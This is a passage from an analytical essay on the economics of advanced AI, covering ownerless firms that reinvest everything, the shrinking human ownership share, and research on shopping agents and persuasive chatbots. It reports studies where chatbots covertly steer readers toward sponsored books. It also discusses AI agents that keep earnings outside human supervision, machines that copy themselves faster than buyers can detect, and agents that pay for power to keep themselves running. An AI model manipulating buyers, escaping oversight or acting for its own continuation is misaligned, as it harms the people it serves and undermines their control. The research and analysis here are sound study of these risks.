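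The rule still needs a time horizon. A planner who counted only this year's purchases would build almost nothing for the future, while one who gave full weight to purchases a century from now might spend decades making machines. The rule would also keep the market's bias towards people with more money, and somebody would have to make every firm follow it.

### Rivals who cannot afford to wait

Competition could push people to reinvest more than they would like. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. After five, by the same formula, it would produce more than seven times as much, and could turn some of that capacity into weapons.

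The more cautious country would therefore have a reason to consume less, even if its people did not care about robots. Each government might prefer that both sides consumed more, but neither could safely do so alone. Binder doubts that a ban would hold. He thinks "someone would say yes," because profits would be enormous and a country that refused would fall behind one that did not.

An arms race is a good reason to expect high investment, but that investment would still depend on people's wants. Governments build up industry because people want safety or power, and the weapons they buy are part of final demand. The race could also end. After the Second World War, consumers' share of American GDP recovered. A machine economy that people built for a war would become pointless only if it kept expanding after the danger had passed and they could no longer stop it. Countries have sometimes agreed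 to limit weapons, although limits on factories that could make either tractors or tanks would be harder to check.

Selection can produce the loop even if nobody wants it or fears a rival. Firms that reinvest their profits grow faster than equally profitable firms that pay them out, so they will eventually own most of the machines, whatever their reasons for reinvesting. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2019) starts from a similar assumption, that firms generally tend to maximise growth within environmental limits.

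But a firm cannot reinvest its profits forever if its human shareholders want the money. They can vote for a dividend, replace the managers, or sell their shares to someone who will do either. Selection could produce a closed loop only among firms that have no owners or whose owners never ask to be paid.

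## Who can claim the wealth as capital accumulates

At any point, the owner of the robot economy could become 165 times richer by waiting ten more periods to consume, but if he always waited, he would never consume anything. A formal condition in economics rules out this endless saving for a household. The condition does not apply to a firm without owners, so such a firm can keep saving when people would stop.

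### Why a household stops saving

Suppose a family has $1 million, earns 5% a year, and spends nothing. After a century it will have about $132 million, which is worth $1 million today if money earns 5%. The same is true of what it will have after two hundred years or a thousand. If the family never spends the money, it gives up consumption worth $1 million today and gets nothing in return.

The transversality condition excludes such plans. It applies to a household that is choosing the best way to spend its wealth over an unlimited future, and it requires that

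e^(−rT) × W(T) → 0 as T grows

Here r is the return, W(T) is the household's wealth at date T, and the first factor converts that wealth into today's value. The household can get richer forever, but its wealth must grow more slowly than the return, so the household has to keep consuming some of its wealth. If it earns 5% and spends 3% of its wealth each year, its wealth grows by 2% a year, and the present value of that wealth shrinks by 3% a year.

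How much a household that lives off its capital should spend depends on its patience. With the logarithmic utility from the bread example, it should spend a fraction of its capital equal to the rate at which it discounts the future, whatever return it earns. Real families don't follow this rule exactly. Some save far more than they will ever use, but their heirs can spend it.

An ownerless firm has nobody who loses by waiting for a payout. If it is instructed to grow, it can reinvest its whole return every year and still be following its instructions. Human shareholders who tire of waiting, by contrast, can sell their shares.

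### How fast the human share would fall

The human ownership share is the fraction of all capital whose returns people can claim. Suppose people live entirely on their capital, earn a return r and consume a fraction c of their wealth each year. Their wealth then grows at r − c. If total capital grows at g, their share changes at the rate

r − c − g

If g equals r, the share shrinks at the rate c. At 3% a year, it halves in 23 years.

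This overstates the decline, because total capital cannot grow at the full return while people are consuming part of it. If people own a share s and ownerless firms reinvest everything, total capital grows at r − cs. The share therefore changes at the rate

r − c − (r − cs) = −c(1 − s)

If people own all capital, their share stays at 100%, however much they consume. If they own 90%, their share at first shrinks by only 0.3% a year, but the decline speeds up as ownerless firms grow. At the start, people have nine dollars of capital for every ownerless dollar. Since ownerless capital grows three percentage points faster, that ratio halves every 23 years and reaches one after about 73 years.

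The table follows an economy that starts with 100 units of capital, a 5% return and 3% consumption.

| Year | People's capital | Ownerless capital | Human ownership share | People's consumption per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 25 | 148 | 35 | 81% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 245 | 122 | 67% | 7.3 |
| 73 | 388 | 385 | 50% | 11.6 |
| 100 | 665 | 1,484 | 31% | 20.0 |

After a century, people own less than a third of the capital but consume more than seven times as much as at the start. A higher return would make them richer without changing their share. At a 10% return, their share would still fall to half of all capital after 73 years, but their capital would by then be about 168 times as large as at the start.

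Wages would slow the decline in people's share of capital, because people could spend their pay and draw less on their capital. Faster growth might speed up the decline if people responded by spending a larger fraction of their wealth. Damon Binder estimates that human consumption would lower growth in a fully automated economy from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, equivalent to consuming 27% of all capital annually. At that rate, people's share would fall from 90% to half in about eight years, though their capital would grow more than thirteenfold over that time.

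### Richer with a smaller share

AI researcher Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects something like this. People could live in great abundance while their share of the economy approached zero, but they would lose control over where the economy went.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had similarly argued that even a tiny share of the income in an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, disagrees in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. He argues that if most of the growth is in something like online services while food stays limited, food prices could rise so far that a tiny share would buy very little.

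This is the bread example with an ownerless firm in place of the rich man. Suppose the supply of land is fixed, and people and firms spend the same fraction of their wealth on renting it. People would then rent 90% of the land at the start of the table and 31% after a century, even though they would be seven times richer by then. They would have plenty of anything machines could make more of, but they could be short of farmland if firms wanted it for solar panels.

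### What firms keep

Pueyo also gives a reason to expect ownerless firms to win. He writes the retained earnings of all firms together as an equation, which in simplified form, with T for taxes, is:

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − T

F is output, w is the wage and L is labour. K is capital, δ is the fraction of it that wears out, and i is the dividends and interest firms pay households per unit of capital. T is taxes minus subsidies. Payments between firms cancel out.

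For example, suppose output is 100, wages are 50 and taxes are 10. Firms have 300 of capital, lose 5% of it to wear and pay households another 5% in dividends and interest. They retain 100 − 50 − 15 − 15 − 10 = 10, so capital grows by about 3.3% a year. If they could produce as much without paying wages, dividends, interest or taxes, they would retain 85 and capital would grow by about 28% a year.

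Pueyo argues that firms grow mainly out of retained earnings, so competition should favour those that keep the most. Wages might not fall to zero, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines use scarce minerals. But they would fall to the minimum people need to survive and work. Dividends could disappear, since firms that paid them would lose out to firms that have no effective owners or are owned by other firms.

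He calls the role of people who live on such profits "parasitic". Parasites in nature die in large numbers and survive by reproducing quickly, which shareholders cannot do, so he expects the payments to be unstable. Managers and capital owners would be no safer than workers. He finds some hope in this because it gives the rich a reason to help change the system.

The argument is a thought experiment that assumes governments leave markets alone and technology is close to its physical limits. Even under those assumptions, it treats dividends as money lost to growth, which is often wrong. Suppose a firm earns 10% on its capital and pays out 6% of that capital in dividends. If its shareholders consume 2% and use the other 4% to buy new shares in the firm, it grows by 8%, two points less than a firm that pays no dividends. Human-owned firms therefore grow more slowly only because people consume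 some of the earnings, and the ownership formula already accounts for that consumption.

An individual firm has little choice about wages and taxes. If it pays less than its rivals, its workers leave, and if it stops paying taxes, the government can seize its assets. Competition between countries might push taxes down, but that depends on politics as well as on which firms grow fastest.

### Can shareholders get their money out?

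Shareholders can vote for a dividend, but Beren doubts they have much control. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them, and managers know far more about the business. Owners can usually prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers would work faster and coordinate better, so people could lose control of firms they still legally owned.

Firms that pay out less may also last longer. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) examines the old argument that competition eliminates every firm that does not maximise profit. It defines profit as the present value of what investors can expect to receive. In the model, earnings vary randomly, and each addition to capital is less productive than the last. A manager who maximises profit therefore lets the firm's capital grow to a certain level and pays out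 everything above it. Because capital never grows beyond that level, a run of losses eventually bankrupts the firm.

Suppose a firm starts with $5 million and each year has a 60% chance of earning $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. If it pays out everything above $5 million, it is certain to fail eventually, after about 74 years on average. If it keeps everything, the chance that it ever fails is 13%.

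Dutta and Radner found that if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, practically all the survivors after a long time will be firms that did not maximise profit. Such firms can still attract investors at the start if their opportunities are good enough to meet the market return without paying out as much as possible. But the people who own these firms may want the cash. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that takeovers could change their result. A buyer could acquire a firm with a large cash reserve and pay it out.

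Industrial foundations are nonprofits that own businesses. Denmark has many of them, and the Carlsberg Foundation was the first. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, note that these foundations are patient because no one has a claim to their profits or can demand a dividend. After adjusting for size and other differences, the companies they own have more equity than other firms, by about 11% of total assets. These companies have a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other firms.

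Part of that gap comes from the way foundations acquire companies. A founder typically donates the shares when the business is already mature, perhaps 30 years old, so companies that fail young never come under foundation ownership. Thomsen and colleagues also found no clear difference between foundation-owned and family-owned firms in how likely they were to close or be sold, so patient human owners may do about as well as foundations.

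Foundation ownership also has a drawback. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) points out that companies may grow more slowly if they cannot raise money by selling shares to the public. Pueyo's equation leaves this out. A firm that gives no one a claim on its profits can keep all of them, but it cannot attract shareholders whose investment might have quickly doubled its capital.

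Denmark has nearly 1,000 foundation-controlled companies among some 300,000 active businesses, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. Companies in which foundations have significant stakes make up half of the C20, an index of the country's largest listed companies. Firms without ordinary owners can therefore become very large, but they have not driven out other firms in the century and a half since the Carlsberg Foundation began. They also do not reinvest everything they earn, because many of the foundations give money to research and other causes, and the listed companies pay dividends to human shareholders as well as to foundations.

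### The first ownerless dollar

When people own all capital, their share stays at 100% however much they consume, so consumption alone cannot create an ownerless firm. Someone or something has to supply its first capital. If people consume 3% of their capital a year, ownerless firms that start with a thousandth of all capital would take about 230 years to own half of it. Starting with a millionth would only double that time, to about 460 years.

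A gift is the most obvious source, as with the Danish foundations or Kulveit's foundation for science. Beren describes another, which he calls value leakage. If an owner rents computing power to an independent AI agent for $100 a day, and the agent can earn $130 a day with it, the agent keeps $30. To capture that $30, the owner would need to know what the computing power was worth to that agent and charge each customer a different price. In a fast-changing economy, owners would often guess wrong, and the agents could save the difference.

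Beren compares this with the landowners who dominated Europe before the Industrial Revolution. They could estimate what a field would yield and charge the tenant nearly all of it, but they couldn't tell what a site was worth to someone building a factory, so industrialists kept much of the gain and eventually overtook them. He warns that if even 1% of value goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share will shrink geometrically.

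How fast that would happen depends on whether the 1% is a share of people's wealth or of their profits. If ownerless agents gained 1% of people's wealth each year, while people consumed 3% of it, the human share would fall from 100% to 50% in about 40 years. If they gained 1% of people's profits instead, with a 5% return on wealth, it would take about 135 years.

But the landowners lost their position to other people. When an AI agent works for a person, the extra $30 belongs to that person, however badly the computing power was priced. People lose wealth to an agent only if it can keep what it earns, and the law does not currently let a program own property. Beren himself sees little commercial reason to build independent agents, since a company would rather have an agent that works for it. He expects them to come from mistakes, people with hostile aims or a gradual loosening of supervision.

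### Machines that copy themselves too often

Pueyo's argument relies on competition selecting firms that grow, but people can influence what competition selects. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI systems as long as people choose which ones to keep. Buyers could select for obedience, much as breeders have selected for docility in animals. The danger would be greater if AI systems reproduced without human supervision.

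However, buyers can only select for what they can see. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and copies of themselves. A person decides how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software determines how its output is split between goods and copies. In an efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself, and the rest of its output is goods for people. Then a copying error produces a few machines that make slightly more copies and slightly fewer goods.

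If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can contain the error, because the deviant machines sell for nothing and giving them enough electricity to spread is unprofitable. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart at all, the deviant ones get as much electricity as the others and gradually take over. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines produce only machines.

In the intermediate case, buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with some random error. Ely and Szentes proved that the efficient economy is still unstable, however small the error is. An example with invented numbers shows why. Normal machines make one copy, and the count can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones. Buyers therefore reject a machine's copies only if the count is above 1.1.

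| Copies made | Chance of rejection | Copies that survive, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

Machines that make 5% too many copies die out because buyers reject them, but those that make 1% too many spread. As the deviation gets smaller, the risk of rejection falls much faster than the advantage from extra copies.

The theorem does not cover how long this takes. In the example, machines that make 1% too many copies double in number relative to normal ones about every 140 generations. With five-year generations, that is 700 years, though software can copy itself much faster than a factory can build robots. Buyers could also detect the excess more easily than the model allows. If they averaged the counts from thousands of related machines, most of the random error would cancel out, and a 1% excess would be obvious.

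In this model, people own every firm and all the electricity throughout, even in the outcome where they consume nothing. By then, machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so people's ownership brings them no income.

### Buying into firms that AI creates

People might keep their legal rights and still miss most of the growth. An index fund buys small stakes in many companies, so its investors share in their growth. But Beren argues that much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new firms that are not yet in any index. Even today, nobody can buy a stake in every start-up in Silicon Valley. Some start-ups also need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

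In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell reports that the share of US corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. He attributes the rise mainly to ideas and technology, which outsiders find hard to value. A large fund can afford to investigate a start-up before buying in, but someone with $500 to invest can't. If a few rich investors come to hold nearly all the money, firms will also have less reason to sell shares to the public.

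*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people who lose their wages will still have income from capital, and that highly capable AI can invest for them. On this view, an AI system that is good at finding or founding new firms can work for human investors instead of competing with them. The AI would have to hand over what it earns, which seems a modest demand compared with understanding everything people value.

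Access matters most if ownerless firms already exist and can earn more than people do. In the earlier example, the human share took 73 years to fall from 90% to half. It would take 55 years if people earned one percentage point less than ownerless firms, and about 27 if they earned five points less. Keeping small investors out of private firms mainly moves wealth from some people to others. It doesn't create such a gap by itself, because people still own those firms, as founders or through funds.

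Giving everyone good advice would not stop that either. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that equally good AI advisers would give everyone the same return and so freeze today's inequality in place, but this holds only if everyone also spends the same fraction of their wealth. Trammell expects the families that save the most to eventually own almost everything in a fully automated economy without heavy taxes on capital. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth to start with, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The human ownership share could therefore stay at 100% while most people owned almost nothing.

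An adviser that invested well could also harm its clients by persuading them never to spend. Pueyo suggests that firms could reduce what they pay their owners by getting the owners to identify with the business, as some firms already do with their employees. The owners' wealth would then grow at the full return, and no ownerless firm's wealth could grow faster. But the owners would keep putting off spending it, like the man who always waited ten more periods for his robots.

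## Whose wants count when algorithms choose, persuade or buy for themselves

An adviser that persuaded its clients never to spend would be changing their wants, which economists usually take as given. A sale shows a firm what someone wants only if the buyer chose the product for her own reasons. AI could make sales a less reliable sign of what people want, because an agent may buy a person something she would not have picked, a seller's AI may persuade her to want it, or an AI may buy products for itself.

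### When an agent does the shopping

People have begun to hand over part of their shopping to AI. About 23% of American consumers made a purchase with its help in December 2025, according to a figure cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

Hadfield and Koh describe two kinds of damage when an agent gets a person's wants somewhat wrong. At given prices, she ends up with a worse basket of goods, just as if she had made the mistake herself. Prices may also stop reflecting how much people want one thing compared with another. The damage to prices disappears if the market is so large that no single consumer affects prices much and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

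Suppose 10,000 shoppers each have $10 and want to spend half on apples and half on pears. Growers bring 10,000 of each fruit, so each apple and each pear costs $5. Then every shopper has an agent do the buying, and each agent spends $1 too much on one fruit and $1 too little on the other.

If the agents err at random, about as many buy too many apples as buy too many pears. Total spending on each fruit typically changes by only about 0.2%, so prices hardly change. But a shopper whose agent buys too many apples gets 1.2 apples and 0.8 pears, which, with logarithmic utility, is as bad for her as losing 2% of her fruit.

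If every agent errs towards apples, apples cost $6 and pears $4. Each shopper still gets one apple and one pear, because the supply is fixed. But a neighbour who eats only apples and does her own shopping gets 1.67 apples for her $10 instead of 2. Growers who follow prices will also replace pear trees with apple trees, although nobody wants more apples. In a market with only four shoppers, this could happen even with random errors, because all four agents would err in the same direction one time in eight.

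An agent's mistakes sometimes help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite work in which the gap between what people want and what their agents choose lowers market prices by enough to outweigh the mistakes. For example, an agent that is too quick to walk away from expensive goods may force a monopolist to charge less. Shoppers may also accept a worse choice to save effort, such as paying 50 cents too much for toothpaste to save ten minutes. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe this trade between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes in *The Coasean Singularity?*.

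### What shopping agents pick

Independence is probably the harder condition to meet, because millions of shoppers may rely on the same few models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shopped there in eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. For each category, the researchers created 500 scenarios, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels.

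All three models picked products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the right half of the page. Claude was about five times as likely to pick a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. A seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could charge roughly twice as much without selling less to Claude or GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

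Labels and ratings mattered too. The table shows what happens to a product that a model would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The same model's biases affect everyone who shops with it, so these errors do not average out among its users. An update to the model can also shift demand when no shopper's wants have changed. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash chose products in the bottom row more often, but the official release that replaced it favored the top row, and a substantial share of its purchases went to different products.

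However, the researchers asked the models only for something that would suit a typical person, so most of these choices cannot be counted as mistakes about what a particular shopper wanted. A better test of error used products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a product rated 0.1 higher in 28.7% of trials. All three models almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand, and newer models made fewer mistakes than older ones. Human shoppers also favour products at the top of the page, but the study did not test any for comparison.

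Sellers can learn which product descriptions a shopping model tends to favor. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. In three quarters of cases the new text had no clear effect, but one phone cover's share of Gemini's purchases rose by 23.6 percentage points.

Researchers at Microsoft put agents on both sides of the market. In the larger version of *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), 100 customer agents dealt with 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as tacos and outdoor seating, and an order was worthless unless it met all of these requirements. An order that did was worth twice its average price. If a meal normally cost $20, a customer who paid $18 would gain $22 if it was suitable and lose $18 if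 it wasn't.

When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also favoured the first business to reply, accepting its offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely taking the third. If most customers used such agents, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking well or charging less.

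Bansal and colleagues gave each agent an exact description of its customer's needs, but in practice agents often have to guess. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels, and the answers were inconsistent. For example, a model might estimate that a traveller would pay $300 for a morning flight and $250 for an evening one. Those answers imply that she would pay $50 to swap the evening flight for the morning one, but the model might also estimate that she would pay $90. An agent that relied on such estimates could buy different tickets for the same traveller depending on which question it started from.

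### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegation with real people and their belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, spending less than ten minutes on each. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then traded without human intervention and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already had.

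In parallel markets run only for the study, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The average price was about $20. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Yet employees rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had each model once in these markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

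One person gains what another loses in such a deal, so the market still serves people, but it serves those with better agents more. If better agents cost more, this will add to the weight the market already gives to richer people's wants.

Bargaining can also destroy value. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom if people choose how tough their agents are. Suppose a bike is worth $60 to the buyer and $40 to the seller. If the buyer's agent will never pay more than $45 and the seller's will never take less than $55, the agents make no deal, and the buyer and seller miss out on a combined gain of $20.

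In Project Deal, items whose sellers had asked for hard bargaining were not significantly less likely to sell. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models accepted most of the offers they received, while people made concessions out of fairness. Agents that accept most offers will seldom lose a good deal, but they may also accept bad ones.

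### Demons and novels

An agent can get a shopper's wants wrong only if she already has some. *The Dependence Effect* (Galbraith, 1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argues that as a society grows richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. Firms create wants deliberately by advertising, and wants also arise when people see what their neighbours have bought.

Galbraith imagined a man who wakes each morning to demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. If the demons come uninvited, it makes sense to supply the shirts. But if he bred the demons himself, and satisfying them makes them work harder, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith concluded that more production does not necessarily mean more welfare.

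Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants, apart from those for food, shelter and sex, but denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before there were novels, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature. Hayek said Galbraith's reasoning would make all art worthless.

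Hayek also thought Galbraith had confused influencing wants with determining them. Every producer tries to persuade consumers, but so do its rivals, and people learn even more from one another. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers wanted.

Hayek was right that the origin of a want does not determine how much it matters. But it is unclear how much a person gains when a firm gives her a want and then satisfies it. Suppose she has ten wants and can satisfy eight. If the firm adds one and satisfies it, she has satisfied nine out of eleven. She has one more pleasure and as many frustrations as before. One way to tell whether a new want is good for her is to ask whether she is glad to have acquired it. Few readers of Austen would wish to lose their taste for her novels, but many smokers would happily stop wanting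 cigarettes.

### Five-year-olds and adults

Kulveit compares people who face much more capable AI with a five-year-old among adults. Her parents can force her to do things, but they often don't need to, because they can change what she wants by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. She picks up many of their beliefs anyway. She also knows so little about the world that a dishonest adult could easily cheat her.

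Persuasion can change people's tastes as well as what they know, as when an adult gets a child to hand over her bicycle by making her afraid of it. The reply that a persuasive AI changes only what buyers know is fair for a seller who tells the truth about a product, but it doesn't cover this kind of persuasion.

The influences Hayek relied on would not protect the child very well. If two ice cream sellers compete for her pocket money, she gets a choice of ice cream, but neither advises her to save the money. The example of other children helps only if the sellers have not persuaded them too, and one AI could talk to all of them at once. Her best protection is an adult on her side. An adult shopper might get similar help from her own AI agent, but she would then depend on advice she could not judge.

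Adults do have defences that small children lack. They remember bad purchases, compare experiences with friends, and can refuse to deal with a seller they distrust, even if they cannot answer his arguments. They can also vote for laws that restrain him. Hayek's reply therefore holds for ordinary advertising. It may also hold for persuasive AI if buyers have equally capable advisers. As Hayek's concession implies, it fails for a seller who has as much power over buyers' wants as a parent has over a child's.

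Children have special legal protection, and Kulveit thinks adults may come to need similar protection against some kinds of influence. This would be hard to reconcile with consumer sovereignty, because someone other than the consumer would have to decide which influences on her wants were acceptable.

### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi and colleagues measured how far today's AI models can steer a buyer. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and randomly picked a fifth of the books on display to promote as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

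| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page put them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot put them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers to pick them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

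A random choice would give 20%. The detection score is the fraction of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted, or zero if she noticed no bias. The labels and warning did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The chatbots rarely lied outright. They praised the sponsored books and tailored the pitch to the reader, but the best predictor of success was how they treated the other books. They added caveats to those or described them in a few dull words.

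It is less clear that readers were worse off. After choosing, they could keep the book or take $1. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes it more cautiously as no significant decline in one measured outcome.

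The caution is justified. In a pilot, nearly everyone took $2 in cash over their book, so most participants apparently valued the book at less than that, and persuasion could do them little harm. The catalogue also came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, so even a random pick was probably decent. A chatbot that steered people to the wrong mortgage could do far more harm.

The researchers then told participants which books the shop had promoted and let them reconsider. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by 1.2 points in the search group. Some participants therefore rejected their choice after learning about the promotion, but most who had originally kept their book still wanted it.

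These results support Galbraith only in part. The participants had all come to choose a book, so the chatbot changed which book they wanted without having to make them want a book. The experiment also did not test what would happen if a second chatbot recommended other books, or if the reader's own agent checked the advice. An agent might be harder to sway than its owner, since all three models in Allouah and colleagues' shop penalized products labelled "Sponsored". But this would not help much if the company supplying the agent also sold the advertising.

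### When an AI buys for itself

An AI consumer is an AI system that spends resources on its own ends rather than on producing for someone else. Kulveit argues that such spending should probably count as consumption. If an AI owned capital and had goals, its wants could replace human owners' wants at the end of the supply chain.

The opposing view is that AI systems will buy things only to become more productive. An agent's spending on computing power or repairs would then be investment, like a carmaker's spending on a new press. Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about media and technology, unintentionally gives an example in *When AIs become consumers* (2025). He imagines trillions of AI customers that earn cryptocurrency as contractors and spend it on the energy, memory and processing power they need "to do their jobs better". They are therefore workers who buy their own tools, and the demand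 for their work has to come from someone else.

One way to separate the two views is to ask whether the purchase would continue if it raised nobody's output. If it would stop, the demand is derived; otherwise, the buyer wants the product for its own sake. People routinely want products in this second way. Lunch helps a woman do her job, for example, but she also eats it on holiday.

When an AI that manages a data centre buys chips, the purchase is investment rather than consumption, even if no person approves it. The AI wants the chips because customers will pay for computing, and it would stop buying them if they produced nothing. Electricity is harder to classify. If an agent pays for power only while it has work to do, the power is an input. If it kept paying after its last customer had left, because it wanted to keep running, it would be consuming power much as a person consumes food.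 The electricity bill would look the same in both cases, and national accounts would not record the difference.

The test needs to cover income as well as output, so that a buyer is a consumer only if the purchase would continue when it raised nobody's output or income. Suppose a trading agent pays $100 for a faster connection, which lets it take $150 from slower traders. If the test covered only output, the agent would wrongly count as a consumer, because it would keep paying even though nobody's output had risen. It wants the connection only for the money, so under the corrected test it doesn't count as a consumer, and neither would the buyers of the floating trading platforms that puzzled Alexander.

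An AI that collected something for its own sake would count as a consumer. The nearest real case comes from Project Deal, in which an employee, Mikaela, told her Claude agent that it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which it called "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". Anthropic now keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf. The balls raise nobody's output or income, but Mikaela supplied the money and the idea of a gift. She was paying to see what Claude would choose, so she was the consumer. The agent would have been the consumer if it had bought the balls unprompted, with earnings that no person could claim.

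The test can also distinguish between two economies that look identical. An ownerless firm with instructions to grow buys robots because they help it make more robots. It would stop if they produced nothing, so a closed loop of such firms has no consumers. An AI that simply wanted as many robots as possible would keep buying them anyway, so it would count as a consumer. A steelmaker couldn't tell these two customers apart as long as both were growing. Whether the AI's satisfaction matters morally is a separate question.

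*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) predicts that most AI agents will act for people and that few will pursue their own survival, because agents that did would be risky and have little economic use. This is a sensible forecast of what companies will build on purpose, but it is less reassuring about agents that someone releases as an experiment.

### Whether language models have wants

To be a consumer, an AI would need fairly stable goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models have them to some degree. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also tested whether scoring each outcome on a single scale could predict a model's choices. Larger models had firmer preferences, which changed less when the researchers presented the same comparison differently.

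Other work has found less stability in models' choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options in eight situations, each described differently. Changing the description shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others. Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence to assume that AI agents will behave like the consumers in economics textbooks.

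Even if a model's stated preferences are stable, they may not be wants. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) identified the outcomes that models said they preferred, then offered those outcomes as rewards for good work. No model did better on any task when offered an outcome it preferred than when offered one it disliked or nothing. This is good evidence that the preferences these models report do not motivate them the way wages motivate people. But the rewards were only promises, and a model might respond differently to something it could actually receive.

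A more direct experiment would let an agent keep what it earned and offer it things useless for its work. If the agent repeatedly gave up money for the same useless thing, however the seller described it, the agent would have something like a want of its own. Mikaela's agent bought its ping-pong balls with her money, so it gave up nothing.

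## What backs money and share prices when firms trade mostly with each other

Mikaela's agent could buy ping-pong balls because the seller expected to spend her $3 on something else. Money is a means of payment, gives prices a common unit, and lets people sell something now and buy something later.

Firms that sold only to one another would still need money. If each of the 398 industries in Binder's tables made one product and traded it by barter, a cement maker that needed a drill would have to find a drill maker that needed cement, and there would be 79,003 exchange rates between pairs of products. With money, there would be 398 prices. Von Neumann's method gives the ratios between these prices but not their level, so it can't determine whether a robot costs $2 or $2 million. It also doesn't explain why a firm would accept dollars for a robot.

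### Taking money because others will

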